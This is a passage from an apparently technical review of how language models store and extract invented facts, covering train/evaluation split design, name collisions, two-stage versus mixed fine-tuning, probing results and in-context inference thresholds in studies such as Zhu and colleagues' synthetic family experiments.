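Suppose a training family also contains a Gregory Joel Henderson, but with a different wife. The training data then includes two accounts of Gregory's marriage, along with question-answer pairs that give the other wife's name. The model is therefore more likely to give that name when tested on Gregory's wife. Because this answer counts as wrong, such a collision tends to lower the score.

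Including one person from a test question in a training family doesn't leak the answer, because the program draws the family's other members afresh. A training family could reveal the answer only if it contained both people in the question. Even at N = 100,000, the expected number of tested couples and friends who appear together in a training family is about 0.0006.

The answer "Noah Dylan Martinez" could also appear among the trained answers, but this would not help the model guess it. At N = 100,000, the training families use about 26 percent of all possible names, so they should also contain about 26 percent of the correct answers. A model that guessed only among names it had trained on would be right once in a million times, as often as one that guessed among all names.

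Zhu and colleagues find that accuracy on the stored facts falls as N grows, and they attribute this mainly to the model's limited capacity. Collisions may contribute, but they can't explain most of the fall. At N = 200,000, accuracy on questions about implied relations is below 5 percent, even though about 30 percent of those questions should involve two people who have no namesake in the training families.

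Collisions are a bigger problem for tests that supply the facts in the prompt, because those tests are supposed to use unseen entities. Each prompt names two people. If the program draws their names the same way, the chance that at least one of them has a namesake in the training families is 11 percent at N = 20,000 and 45 percent at N = 100,000. When a name does repeat, the model still needs the prompt to find the answer, but the name is no longer unseen, and the model's weights may contain facts that conflict with the prompt.

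The simplest remedy is to reject any evaluation name that already occurs in a training family. This makes the two sets slightly dependent, since anyone who knew the training names could rule them out as answers, but the effect is negligible. At N = 100,000, the chance of a correct blind guess would rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 741,000. A researcher could also divide the million names between training and evaluation before drawing any, which would make the exclusion a fixed rule of the generator.

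Even when no full name appears in both sets, the names in both sets use the same parts, so a person who is new to the model still has a name made of familiar words. There are 10,000 combinations of first and middle name, and at N = 20,000 the program draws 60,000 training names, so about six people in the training families have names that begin "Gregory Joel".

### What to keep apart

Researchers who split data into training and evaluation sets have to decide what must not appear in both. The table compares several choices from recent work with the weakest one, which is to split by individual example.

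| Unit of the split | What it keeps out of training | What can still appear on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The test question itself | Other questions about the same person or thing |
| Person or other named entity | Every example about that entity | Related entities and shared source documents |
| Gene | Every instruction that mentions the gene | Genes with similar functions |
| Content item | Every question about one film, game or piece of music | Its studio, artist or series |
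| Random seed | The facts drawn for the test, apart from chance repeats | The lists, rules and templates |
| Whole pipeline | The templates and habits of the program that made the test | Topics that many people ask about |

Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026), in *IRC-Bench*, show why splitting data by example is risky. They ask models to identify a person, place or event from a first-person recollection that never names it, such as a passage about a "surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii". They have 25,136 passages about 12,337 entities, or about two per entity. If they had put a random 80 percent of the passages in training and an entity had one of its two passages in the test, the other would have been in training about 80 percent of the time, with the same correct answer. They report that earlier benchmarks allowed this, and they instead put all the passages about an entity on the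 same side of the split.

Splitting examples by entity doesn't by itself separate their source documents. Aperstein and colleagues made about 16 passages from each interview transcript. A test passage about the attack on Pearl Harbor and a training passage about the internment order that followed could therefore come from the same speaker, and the training passage might contain clues to the attack.

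Kim and colleagues split their data by content item, so all questions about the same film go into either training or evaluation. They make several questions from each film, and a model could otherwise train on a question about a film's tagline and then be tested on one about its budget. The split still allows training questions about other films from the same studio. A studio's earlier films are legitimate evidence for predicting how a new film will do, but they would be a leak in a test of whether the model can judge a film from its content alone.

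Splitting by item also does not control what a model read in pretraining. Kim and colleagues therefore base their main results on items released since January 1, 2026, after the training cutoff of every model they tested, except for questions about users, which have no release date. The leading commercial models scored up to 19.1 percentage points lower on these items than on older ones. Two small models that the team fine-tuned dropped by less than five points, so the newer questions are probably not much harder in themselves. The larger drops suggest that the commercial models relied partly on what they remembered about older items.

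Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, split their training and evaluation data by gene. They fine-tune models on biomedical material, have the models write gene profiles, and convert the profiles into numbers used to predict the genes' properties. No gene profiled in the evaluation appears in any training instruction, even in passing. The two sets of genes are still not independent. Genes that descend from a common ancestral gene often do similar work, so training on one can help a model describe another. Zhu and colleagues' families, by contrast, have independent facts but probably share some names.

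Tang and colleagues also found that separate files can overlap. They wanted to train on one file of prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and test on another, but 586 of the 1,000 test prompts were also in the training file. They removed the shared prompts by their identifiers before generating any training answers, then searched for shared runs of 13 words to catch overlap between prompts with different identifiers.

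A researcher can produce separate training and evaluation sets for a synthetic dataset by running the generator again with a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with Ledger-QA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about total spending after following simulated conversations. They train a specialist model on an "independently generated" set of the same kind, and it scores 53.0 percent, against 38.2 percent for a general version without that training. Separate generation makes it unlikely that the specialist had memorised the test ledgers, but it had practised the same kinds of question. Its arithmetic did not improve, as its accuracy at adding five random numbers stayed at about 25 percent.

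Zhu and colleagues' independent draws give the same protection as a new seed. The facts are new, but they come from the same lists and follow the same rules. Zhu and colleagues would need to check for repeated names before claiming that the data are also split by person. A new seed gives weaker protection when a language model writes the content, as in Ledger-QA, because the model may tend to repeat the same amounts and phrases in every run.

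Using a different pipeline for each set avoids shared templates as well. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, train assistants on simulated conversations that start from requests in public chat logs, and test them on 138 tasks revised by hand from requests to their own company's assistant. None of the 6,333 candidate training conversations opened with a message that exactly matched a test task, but they found two near-duplicates when they compared short sequences of characters. These had similarities of 0.89 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two pipelines had no data in common, but people in both places had asked about changes to social media algorithms and assumptions on rent growth. After they removed both training conversations, the highest remaining similarity was 0.75.

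The more the training and evaluation sets differ, the harder it is to interpret a low score. A model that could make the inference may still fail a test from another pipeline because the questions have an unfamiliar form. Zhu and colleagues use the same question templates for both sets of families, so a wrong answer about Gregory is unlikely to be due to the wording of the question.

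## What fine-tuning on questions about other facts teaches

Zhu and colleagues' model sees those templates only in the pairs about training families. A model trained on texts without any such pairs can fail almost completely to answer questions. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a March 2026 conference paper, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained Meta model with 3 billion weights, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Given the text up to a fact, the model could then supply the fact 98.7 percent of the time, but it correctly answered only 0.2 percent of questions about the same people. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 2.8 percent, so the model was probably not even giving the right kind of answer.

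### The biography experiments

The practice of fine-tuning on questions about some people and testing on questions about others goes back to experiments that Allen-Zhu and Li published in 2023. Each of their 100,000 invented people has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. In the simplest version, each person has one six-sentence biography that gives the attributes in that order. Only the first sentence contains the person's name.

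Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in one half of the population and tested it on the same six questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

The model learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99 percent of the time. It could also learn the answers to nearly all the questions in the fine-tuning set. But its accuracy on the withheld people was only 9.7 percent, and even that overstates its ability. Accuracy on birth dates was 33 percent, which contributes 5.5 points to the average over six attributes. Always answering "New York" when asked where someone works would contribute another 2.3 points, which leaves about two points for everything else. A model more than five times as large, trained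 for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

The result changed completely when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies or the order of training. The model trains on the texts and then the QA pairs in two-stage training, and on both together in mixed training.

| Biographies of each person | Training | Accuracy on withheld people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two-stage | 9.7 |
| Five, worded differently, sentences in the same order | Two-stage | 41 |
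| Five, worded identically, sentences shuffled | Two-stage | 70 |
| Five, worded differently, sentences shuffled | Two-stage | 96.6 |
| One | Mixed | 86.6 |

The facts and the questions are the same in every row, so neither hard questions nor too few example questions can explain the score of 9.7 percent. To do better, the model had to see the same person described in several ways. Shuffling the sentences of each person's only biography lowered accuracy to 4.4 percent.

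Mixed training worked even with a single biography per person, but the model learned in an unusual order. It first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the people in those questions. It learned the other biographies only later, and could then answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who prepare for an exam with past papers and look up the answers in a textbook. About 80 percent of the training entries were QA pairs, far more than in ordinary pretraining data.

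Researchers still use this design. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) divides 100,000 invented people into two halves, keeping each person in the same half as their friends and enemies. For a quarter of the people in one half, it leaves the questions that require combining two facts out of fine-tuning.

### Where the model stores an attribute

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li used a method called probing to examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token. They froze the pretrained network, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents input tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden states. Such a classifier can only compute weighted sums of these numbers, so it succeeds only if the hidden states already contain the information in a simple form.

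They first probed the model with a classifier at several points as it read a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time at earlier points, but nearly 100 percent of the time at the words immediately before the employer's name. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly every attribute before any of them appeared in the text.

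The two models had learned to predict the employer from different information. In a biography with a fixed order, the birth date, birth city, university and major all come before the employer. Together they identify a person about as well as a name does, so the model can learn the first of these probabilities without learning the second:

- needed for the biography: p(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, major)
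- needed for the question: p(employer | name).

A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gives only the name, so the association the model learned from the biography helps little. Only the name comes before the birth date, which would explain why birth dates were the only attribute the model could often extract. In shuffled biographies, any attribute may come first, so the model has to connect each one to the name.

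Allen-Zhu and Li then gave the model only a name and trained a classifier to predict the six attributes. Across the different versions of the biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned model's accuracy on withheld people. Fine-tuning on questions about other people thus seems to teach a model to read out an attribute that pretraining has already linked to the name, and does much less to create that link.

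Pretraining on texts about some people can improve a model's answers to questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data and fine-tuned only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Training content can therefore raise evaluation scores without containing any information about the evaluated facts, because it changes how the model stores what it reads.

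Probing also predicts what ordinary pretrained models can do with real facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that the models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and assigned a random animal to each answer. If Europe was assigned the crab, a model might train on the statement that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is the crab. They then asked for the emblem of Munich, which they had left out of fine-tuning. The models never saw the rule linking continents to animals, so they had to use what they knew about Munich.

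Across 11 models and 70 relations, accuracy on the withheld items correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how many answers and training items the relation had, and how often the items appeared in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze didn't change how the models stored the facts, so their evidence for a causal link is weaker than that of Allen-Zhu and Li, who changed the text of the biographies and saw both storage and accuracy change.

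### Two-stage and mixed training in a pretrained model

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch. A model such as Llama-3.2-3B has already been trained on many questions and answers, so it might be better at extracting new facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each of their 10,000 people one biography of six sentences in a fixed order and making QA pairs about 5,000 of those people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

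| Training | Facts completed in biographies | Exposed questions | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 98.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two-stage | 97.2 | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Mixed | 97.4 | 98.4 | 74.7 |

Llama did better than the model trained from scratch, but after two-stage training it still couldn't answer most withheld questions. It could complete the biographies about as well after either kind of training, so the failures weren't caused by forgetting them while learning to answer questions. Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion weights, did worse than Llama, answering 10.5 percent of withheld questions correctly after two-stage training and 48.9 percent after mixed training. Pythia forgot some of the biographies in two-stage training, but it could still complete 88.7 percent of the facts.

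Llama's errors follow the pattern the probing results suggest. After two-stage training, it answered 78.9 percent of withheld questions about birth dates, which came first in each biography. Accuracy fell to 47.8 percent for birth cities, 21.7 percent for universities, 19.1 percent for jobs and 16.4 percent for employers. It rose to 31.3 percent for blood type, the last attribute, probably because there are only eight blood types. After mixed training, accuracy on employers was 64.8 percent.

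In a longer version of the paper, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared the model's hidden states when it was about to give the same fact in a biography and in an answer. When the two states were similar enough, the model usually answered correctly. For jobs, the states were this similar for 76 percent of withheld people after mixed training and only 20 percent after two-stage training. They also tested how much the model relied on the earlier sentences of a biography. With only the name and the words that introduce the job, a classifier kept 81.6 percent of its full-text accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8 percent after two-stage training.

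Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training minimises:

- two-stage: first L_text, then L_QA
- mixed: L_text + L_QA.

In mixed training, the same weights must handle biographies and questions at once, which favours representing each fact in a single way. The model learns to do this from the exposed people, who appear in both biographies and questions, and applies it to people who appear only in biographies. In two-stage training, the model has already learned a way to store the biographies before it is trained on any questions. The experiments cover models with up to 4 billion weights that learned the facts during fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or for facts from pretraining.

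### The exposure gap

On withheld people, Llama scores 74.7 percent after mixed training, about twice the 35.9 percent it scores after two-stage training. On exposed people, it scores 98.4 percent after mixed training and 100.0 percent after two-stage training, so a researcher who tested only exposed people might have preferred two-stage training. The exposure gap, which is the exposed score minus the withheld score, is 23.7 points after mixed training and 64.1 points after two-stage training.

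The two halves of the population differ only by chance, so the gap estimates how much training on QA pairs about a person helps the model answer questions about that person, when it has also trained on pairs about other people. Each exposed person has six pairs, one for each attribute, so the gap includes any help that the pairs about someone's university or birth date give the model in answering a question about their job.

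The gap doesn't measure everything that fine-tuning teaches. Accuracy on withheld questions was 0.2 percent after training on biographies alone and 35.9 percent after two-stage training. The pairs about other people must have produced that gain, but the gap doesn't include it. A small gap is also not necessarily a good sign, since the model trained only on biographies has a gap of zero because it failed on both groups.

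The 64.1-point gap also doesn't measure the share of exposed answers that the model recited. The model could probably have extracted about 36 percent of those answers from the biographies without the pairs, but after training on the pairs, it might recite these answers too. Nor does the gap show why the model failed on withheld questions. When accuracy on exposed questions is close to 100 percent, as it is here, the gap adds little information to the withheld score.

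### How few pairs are enough

If the QA pairs mainly teach a model to read out facts it has already stored, a small number might be enough. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their model for 2,000 training families, which normally trains on 14,000 pairs. Accuracy was modest with 10 percent of the pairs (about 1,400). With 20 percent (about 2,800), it was already high on questions about both stated and implied facts.

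For the training families, they also asked the model questions that they had left out of fine-tuning. This is a weaker test than asking about the evaluation families. If they chose the 20 percent at random from all the pairs, about 74 percent of the left-out questions would concern a family with at least one other pair in fine-tuning, which might give away the answer.

A pretrained model may need far fewer pairs. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 100 invented facts for each of five relations. They replaced the relation with a meaningless token. For example, the model learned to complete a person's name and the token with the name of that person's mother, but the word "mother" did not appear. After 20 passes through the facts, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of them, such as "Who is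 Gene Finley's mother?" For the same question about people withheld from fine-tuning, one pass of fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.79.

Wu and colleagues showed a model one question-answer pair about who wrote a book eight times during fine-tuning. The model then answered the same form of question correctly for nearly all 100 books, and its accuracy with new wordings was 76 percent. Memorising the facts more thoroughly beforehand also helped. When they fine-tuned on 50 author facts, accuracy with new wordings was 35 percent if the model had first read the facts three times and 98 percent if it had read them 20 times.

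They also report 76 percent accuracy across all five relations after fine-tuning on 50 facts per relation with one form of question. They describe this as accuracy on unseen facts, but the average seems to include facts used in fine-tuning, because they give the same measure for models trained on all 100 facts. Those models scored 79 percent, so seeing the tested facts during fine-tuning probably added little.

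These results seem to conflict with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model memorised its biographies just as thoroughly but could extract almost nothing from them. The form of the text may explain the difference. In Wu and colleagues' training text, only a name and a token came before each answer, so the model couldn't rely on a person's other attributes. Qwen had also learned the word "mother" in pretraining and only had to connect it to the token, whereas Zhu and colleagues' model had to learn every relation from the families. The token was necessary, since fine-tuning didn't carry over to the withheld facts when Wu and colleagues left it out and trained on bare pairs of names.

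### Questions before documents

Mixed training helps a model store facts in a form it can use to answer questions, which suggests that a model might benefit from seeing questions before it reads a text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, using Wikipedia articles about 2023 whose content was mostly new to Llama-2. They used language models to generate roughly five QA pairs per article and tested Llama-2 on the questions about 256 film articles. They trained it on the text of these test articles but not on their QA pairs, and took the pairs for fine-tuning from 1,720 other film articles.

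| Training | Llama-2 7B (%) | Llama-2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then pairs | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and pairs together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Pairs with their own articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |

Jiang and colleagues call the order in the last row pre-instruction-tuning. A variant that began with the pairs alone reached 48.1 percent with the smaller model. The second row includes 64 question-answer pairs, which Jiang and colleagues mixed in because models that train on documents for several passes tend to stop answering questions. Those 64 pairs may be why adding the full set afterwards, in the third row, helped so little.

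In pre-instruction-tuning, the model reads the test articles last, with no question practice afterward, so the earlier practice must have changed what it learned from them. Reading more film articles can't explain the gain, because training on the other articles without their question-answer pairs, then on the test articles, gave only 26.9 percent. In the standard order, accuracy stayed at about 30 percent when Jiang and colleagues repeated the test articles during the final stage, so forgetting doesn't explain that order's weaker results.

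The practice also carried over to other subjects. When the QA pairs and articles covered topics other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9 percent on the film questions after pre-instruction-tuning, against 23.6 percent after training in the standard order. A model prepared this way also did better on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, scoring 58.1 percent instead of 29.6 percent. None of these models saw the QA pairs for the questions they were tested on, yet their scores varied widely with the order of training. Two models' scores on withheld questions can therefore be compared as measures of ability only if the models were trained in the same order.

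### Why a check on stated facts comes first

Suppose a model can't say who Gregory's wife is. It may not have stored the sentence about her husband, it may have stored the sentence but be unable to retrieve it when asked a question, or it may retrieve the sentence and fail to reverse the relation. Only the last of these is a failure of inference. If answering requires one stored fact and one step of inference, then, leaving aside lucky guesses,

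accuracy on implied facts = share of facts retrieved × share of correct inferences from them.

After two-stage training, Llama could retrieve the employers of only 16.4 percent of withheld people. It would therefore score about 16 percent on questions about the country where a person's employer is based, even if it knew the location of every company.

Retrieval also fails in much larger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the article's text up to that fact, could usually complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The standard for recall was strict, since a model had to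 reliably answer four questions about each fact, including two in the reverse direction.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning is useful in practice, but it complicates a test of extraction because the model may infer a fact instead of retrieving it. Calderon and colleagues therefore didn't allow reasoning when they measured storage.

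Researchers can also check storage without asking any questions. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, give a model the beginning of a passage and compare how probable it finds a true and a false continuation. The model passes if

Σₜ log p(true tokenₜ | context) > Σₜ log p(false tokenₜ | context),

where each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the same continuation. For Gregory's family, the two continuations could state that he is the husband of Noah and that he is the husband of Raymond. Raymond belongs to the same family, so merely associating the names wouldn't be enough. A model that guesses blindly passes half the time, and a model that prefers the true sentence may still be unable to produce it, so this method can test storage but not extraction.

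Before interpreting scores on implied facts, Zhu and colleagues run a "prerequisite check" that tests extraction directly by asking about stated facts. With 2,000 training families, their model correctly answered more than 95 percent of the questions about jobs, which shows that it had learned to answer questions about people it knew only from the evaluation texts. However, its accuracy was only about 50 percent on stated relations between people, compared with more than 95 percent on implied relations.

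That would be impossible under the formula above if both scores depended on the same retrieval. But the check question was "Who is the husband of Noah?", which is much harder because it reverses the order of the names in the text. The question about Gregory's wife keeps that order. A suitable check for it is "Gregory is the husband of who?", which tests recall of the stated fact in the direction the inference requires.

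## Test questions at three distances from the training data

The check on stated facts is one of three tests that Zhu and colleagues give their models. In this test, the training data states the answer. In another, it contains only a fact that implies the answer, and in the last, it contains nothing about the people in the question.

### The three sets of questions

Zhu and colleagues call the sets Memorize QA, Logic QA and in-context Logic QA. The counts below are for one word order, and the in-context examples use first names only.

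| Set | Example | Correct answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize QA, relations | Who holds the relation of husband to Noah Dylan Martinez? | Gregory Joel Henderson | 1,000 |
| Memorize QA, jobs | What is the job of Gregory Joel Henderson? | Voice actor | 1,500 |
| Logic QA, inverse relations | Who holds the relation of wife to Gregory Joel Henderson? | Noah Dylan Martinez | 500 |
| Logic QA, symmetric relations | Who is the friend of Raymond Clayton Morris? | Noah Dylan Martinez | 500 |
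| In-context Logic QA, completion | Douglas acts in the role of wife to Eric. Eric is the husband of … | Douglas | 2,700 |
| In-context Logic QA, question | Douglas acts in the role of wife to Eric. Who is the husband of Douglas? | Eric | 2,700 |

Memorize QA should isolate extraction and in-context Logic QA should isolate inference, while Logic QA requires both.

The in-context test comes in two forms, each with 1,800 items on inverse relations and 900 on symmetric ones. In the completion form, run before SFT, the pretrained model continues a text that stops where a name should come. In the question form, run after SFT, the model answers a question that follows the stated fact. QA pairs can't leak information into the completion form, because it is run before the model trains on any. A difficulty with the question form is that every fine-tuning example is a bare question with its answer,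 so the model is trained to answer from its weights and never from a text in its context.

### More families, more wordings, more layers

With 12 layers, ten paragraphs per family and 2,000 training families, the model correctly answers more than 95 percent of the questions about implied facts. It gets almost none of the in-context items right in either form.

When the number of training families (N) is 5,000, the model completes 18 percent of the inverse relations and 34 percent of the symmetric ones for unseen people. At N = 10,000, it completes more than 95 percent of both. Accuracy on the question form starts to rise sharply only above N = 20,000 and reaches about 85 percent, while accuracy on implied facts falls to below 5 percent at N = 200,000.

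The amount of training doesn't explain the in-context gain. At N = 20,000, completion accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent after about 20 passes through the corpus, or about 730 weight updates. The model with 2,000 families had about 8,300 updates of the same size and still scored near zero.

Rewording the same families more often doesn't help either. At N = 2,000, Zhu and colleagues raised the number of paragraphs per family (K) from 10 to 15, 30, 50 and 100, and in-context accuracy stayed at zero. With K = 100, the model trains on 200,000 paragraphs, the same amount of text as with 20,000 families and K = 10, but it learns to complete the sentences only with 20,000 families.

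Some rewording is necessary, however. At N = 10,000, in-context accuracy is low with one or three paragraphs per family, much better with five and above 95 percent with ten. Too few wordings also weaken performance on implied facts. By contrast, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), more varied drawings of each handwritten character improved in-context learning but lowered accuracy on what the model had to remember.

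The number of layers (L) affects the two scores differently. With one layer, the model does poorly on both tests, and completion accuracy is around 10 percent. With two layers, accuracy on implied facts stays near zero at every N, but completion accuracy climbs to about 85 percent once N exceeds 10,000. With three layers, the model can do well on implied facts at N = 2,000, but its accuracy falls as N grows, as it does with 12 layers.

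Zhu and colleagues also continued pretraining GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the text about the families. They did no SFT on this model and ran only the completion test.

| Training families | Inverse relations completed (%) | Symmetric relations completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 10,000 | 20.23 | 23.37 |
| 20,000 | 35.34 | 37.28 |
| 30,000 | 37.53 | 38.34 |
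| 50,000 | 98.89 | 99.32 |

The pretrained model needs more families than the one trained from scratch, perhaps because it must first unlearn other ways of continuing such sentences. The jump between 30,000 and 50,000 is just as steep.

### How firm the thresholds are

Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, because training from scratch is expensive. This matters most where accuracy jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. On a similar counting task, accuracy rose suddenly with model size for one seed and smoothly for another, with the same data and settings.

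Models also differ in when they acquire an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed, and some of the smaller models never acquired it.

With a different seed, GPT-2 small might therefore have jumped at 30,000 families, or failed to jump at 50,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the opposite trends, because they hold across many separately trained models. For example, at N = 2,000, models with five different values of K all scored near zero in context.

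### Two abilities

Zhu and colleagues' models show the pattern that psychologists who study brain injuries call a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Psychologists take this as evidence that A and B are not one ability tested at two levels of difficulty, because if they were, anyone who passed the harder test should also pass the easier one.

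| Model | Implied facts | Completion with unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2,000 training families | Above 95% | Near 0% |
| 2 layers, more than 10,000 training families | Near 0% | Up to about 85% |

The two scores must therefore depend on at least partly different abilities. This is evidence against the natural description of Logic QA as retrieval followed by the same inference that the in-context test requires. If that description were right, a model that scored 95 percent on implied facts could make the inference, and would score at least as high when the prompt supplied the facts it otherwise had to retrieve.

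The low scores on implied facts are the easier of the two results to explain. In the 12-layer models, accuracy on stated facts also approaches zero above 100,000 families, so the low scores on implied facts are weak evidence about inference. The same may be true of the two-layer models, for which Zhu and colleagues report only the scores in the table.

The near-zero in-context score at N = 2,000 is more surprising, because each prompt names two people and picking one at random would be right about half the time. The model must usually name someone who isn't in the prompt or repeat the name it has just read, so it fails before any knowledge of husbands and wives matters.

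Zhu and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer of the models into token probabilities. At N = 2,000, the average probability of the correct first name never rose above about 15 percent, and it dropped in the last layers. At N = 10,000 and 20,000, it began to climb around the fifth layer and approached 100 percent by the final layer.

### Capacity or timing?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the falling score on implied facts to interference and limited capacity, because a model of fixed size must distinguish more and more names. They regard the in-context score as a more direct measure of whether a model has learned the rule. They suggest that above a certain number of families, the model switches from relying on words that occur together to using a reusable rule.

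One of their results supports the capacity explanation. At N = 50,000, accuracy on stated facts keeps improving as they add layers, even beyond 30. They also write that extra layers raise accuracy on implied facts at large N, but the caption of the figure they cite for this describes in-context performance.

A rough calculation suggests that space alone is not the limit. To record one training family, a model needs three names out of a million, three jobs out of 300 and two relations out of three:

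3 log₂ 1,000,000 + 3 log₂ 300 + 2 log₂ 3 ≈ 88 bits.

For 200,000 families, this comes to about 17.5 million bits. A 12-layer model of this kind has about 124 million weights, or about seven for every bit. Memorising the exact wording and sentence order of all ten paragraphs would take about four times as many bits, still fewer than the number of weights. Training may not be able to use all that capacity.

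In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) offer a different explanation for a similar pattern. They trained a small network to label items. Each item also appeared with its label among 100 examples in the prompt, so the network could either memorise the labels or copy them from the prompt. It memorised them when there were far fewer than about 10,000 different items and copied them when there were far more. Near that number, which it did depended on the random seed.

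In their analysis, separate parts of the network memorise and copy, so the two don't compete for space. They compete over errors, because a network learns only from predictions that are still wrong. Early in training, the

speed of learning to copy ∝ c₁ / n,

where n is the number of examples in the prompt and c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. If memorisation finishes first, c₁ falls to zero and copying never develops. More items take longer to memorise, which gives copying time to develop. It then removes most of the errors, and memorisation slows down.

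The same could happen with invented families. A training paragraph states both that Edward is Gabriel's husband and that Gabriel is Edward's wife. The model can predict the name that ends the later sentence by remembering the family or by copying from the earlier sentence. With only 2,000 families, the model may memorize them before it learns to copy, but with 20,000 it should learn to copy first. Zhu and colleagues observed this order, with completion accuracy rising before accuracy on implied facts.

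Longer training on 200,000 families should eventually restore the lost facts if memorisation has only slowed down, but it won't if the model lacks room. Longer training might also damage in-context performance. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), real language models lost some of their ability to learn from the prompt when made to memorise more.

### Answering from co-occurrence

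A model can score 95 percent on implied facts without inferring anything. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) distinguishes correct completions that come from exact recall, from a shallow heuristic and from guessing, and a very simple heuristic is available here.

All four sentence forms for relations put the two people in the same order, so Gregory's name comes before Noah's in every evaluation sentence that links them. A model could answer "Who is the wife of Gregory?" with the name that follows Gregory's, and do the same for Raymond's friend. It would then answer all 1,000 questions in this word order correctly. A score above 95 percent still rules out a random choice between the other two members of the family.

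Questions about Noah are more revealing, because the text links Noah to both Gregory and Raymond. "Noah is the wife of who?" has a different answer from "Noah is the friend of who?", so the model has to use the relation word. Accuracy is far lower on such questions, but they also reverse the order of the names in the text, which alone could explain the failures. The score of about 50 percent on stated relations does not establish that the model uses the relation word, because a model that knew both people linked to Noah but ignored the word "husband" would still get about half of the questions like "Who is the husband of Noah?" right.

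Large pretrained models learn associations of this kind. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3 8B on 20 pairs of invented facts, with each fact worded in ten ways. In one pair, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. The model then answered every direct question correctly, but only 58.2 percent of multiple-choice questions and 38.8 percent of questions that combined two facts. It had learned which names go together but not how they are related, since its probability for "Copperton" was about the same after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

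The failure depended on the form of the text. When Zhang, Li and Wu conveyed the same facts indirectly, by assigning colours to several cities and then stating the capital's colour, accuracy rose to 98.8 percent on multiple-choice questions and 92.5 percent on combined facts. The model could no longer rely on which city appeared most often with the country.

There are reasons to think that Zhu and colleagues' models do use relation words. In every training family, two of the four QA pairs about relations ask about the middle person, who has two partners. Fine-tuning therefore rewards the model for distinguishing "husband" from "friend", and the model may do the same with Gregory. Studies of other models also support this view. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that when language models recall facts, information about the relation begins to control the output 10 to 16 layers before information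 about the entity does. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, models trained from scratch on invented relations developed an internal structure that helped them infer unseen reverse facts.

These findings make it less likely that the models ignore the relation altogether. But Gregory has only one partner in the text, so a model would get the same score on the questions about him whether or not it uses the relation.

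### Naming the other person in the prompt

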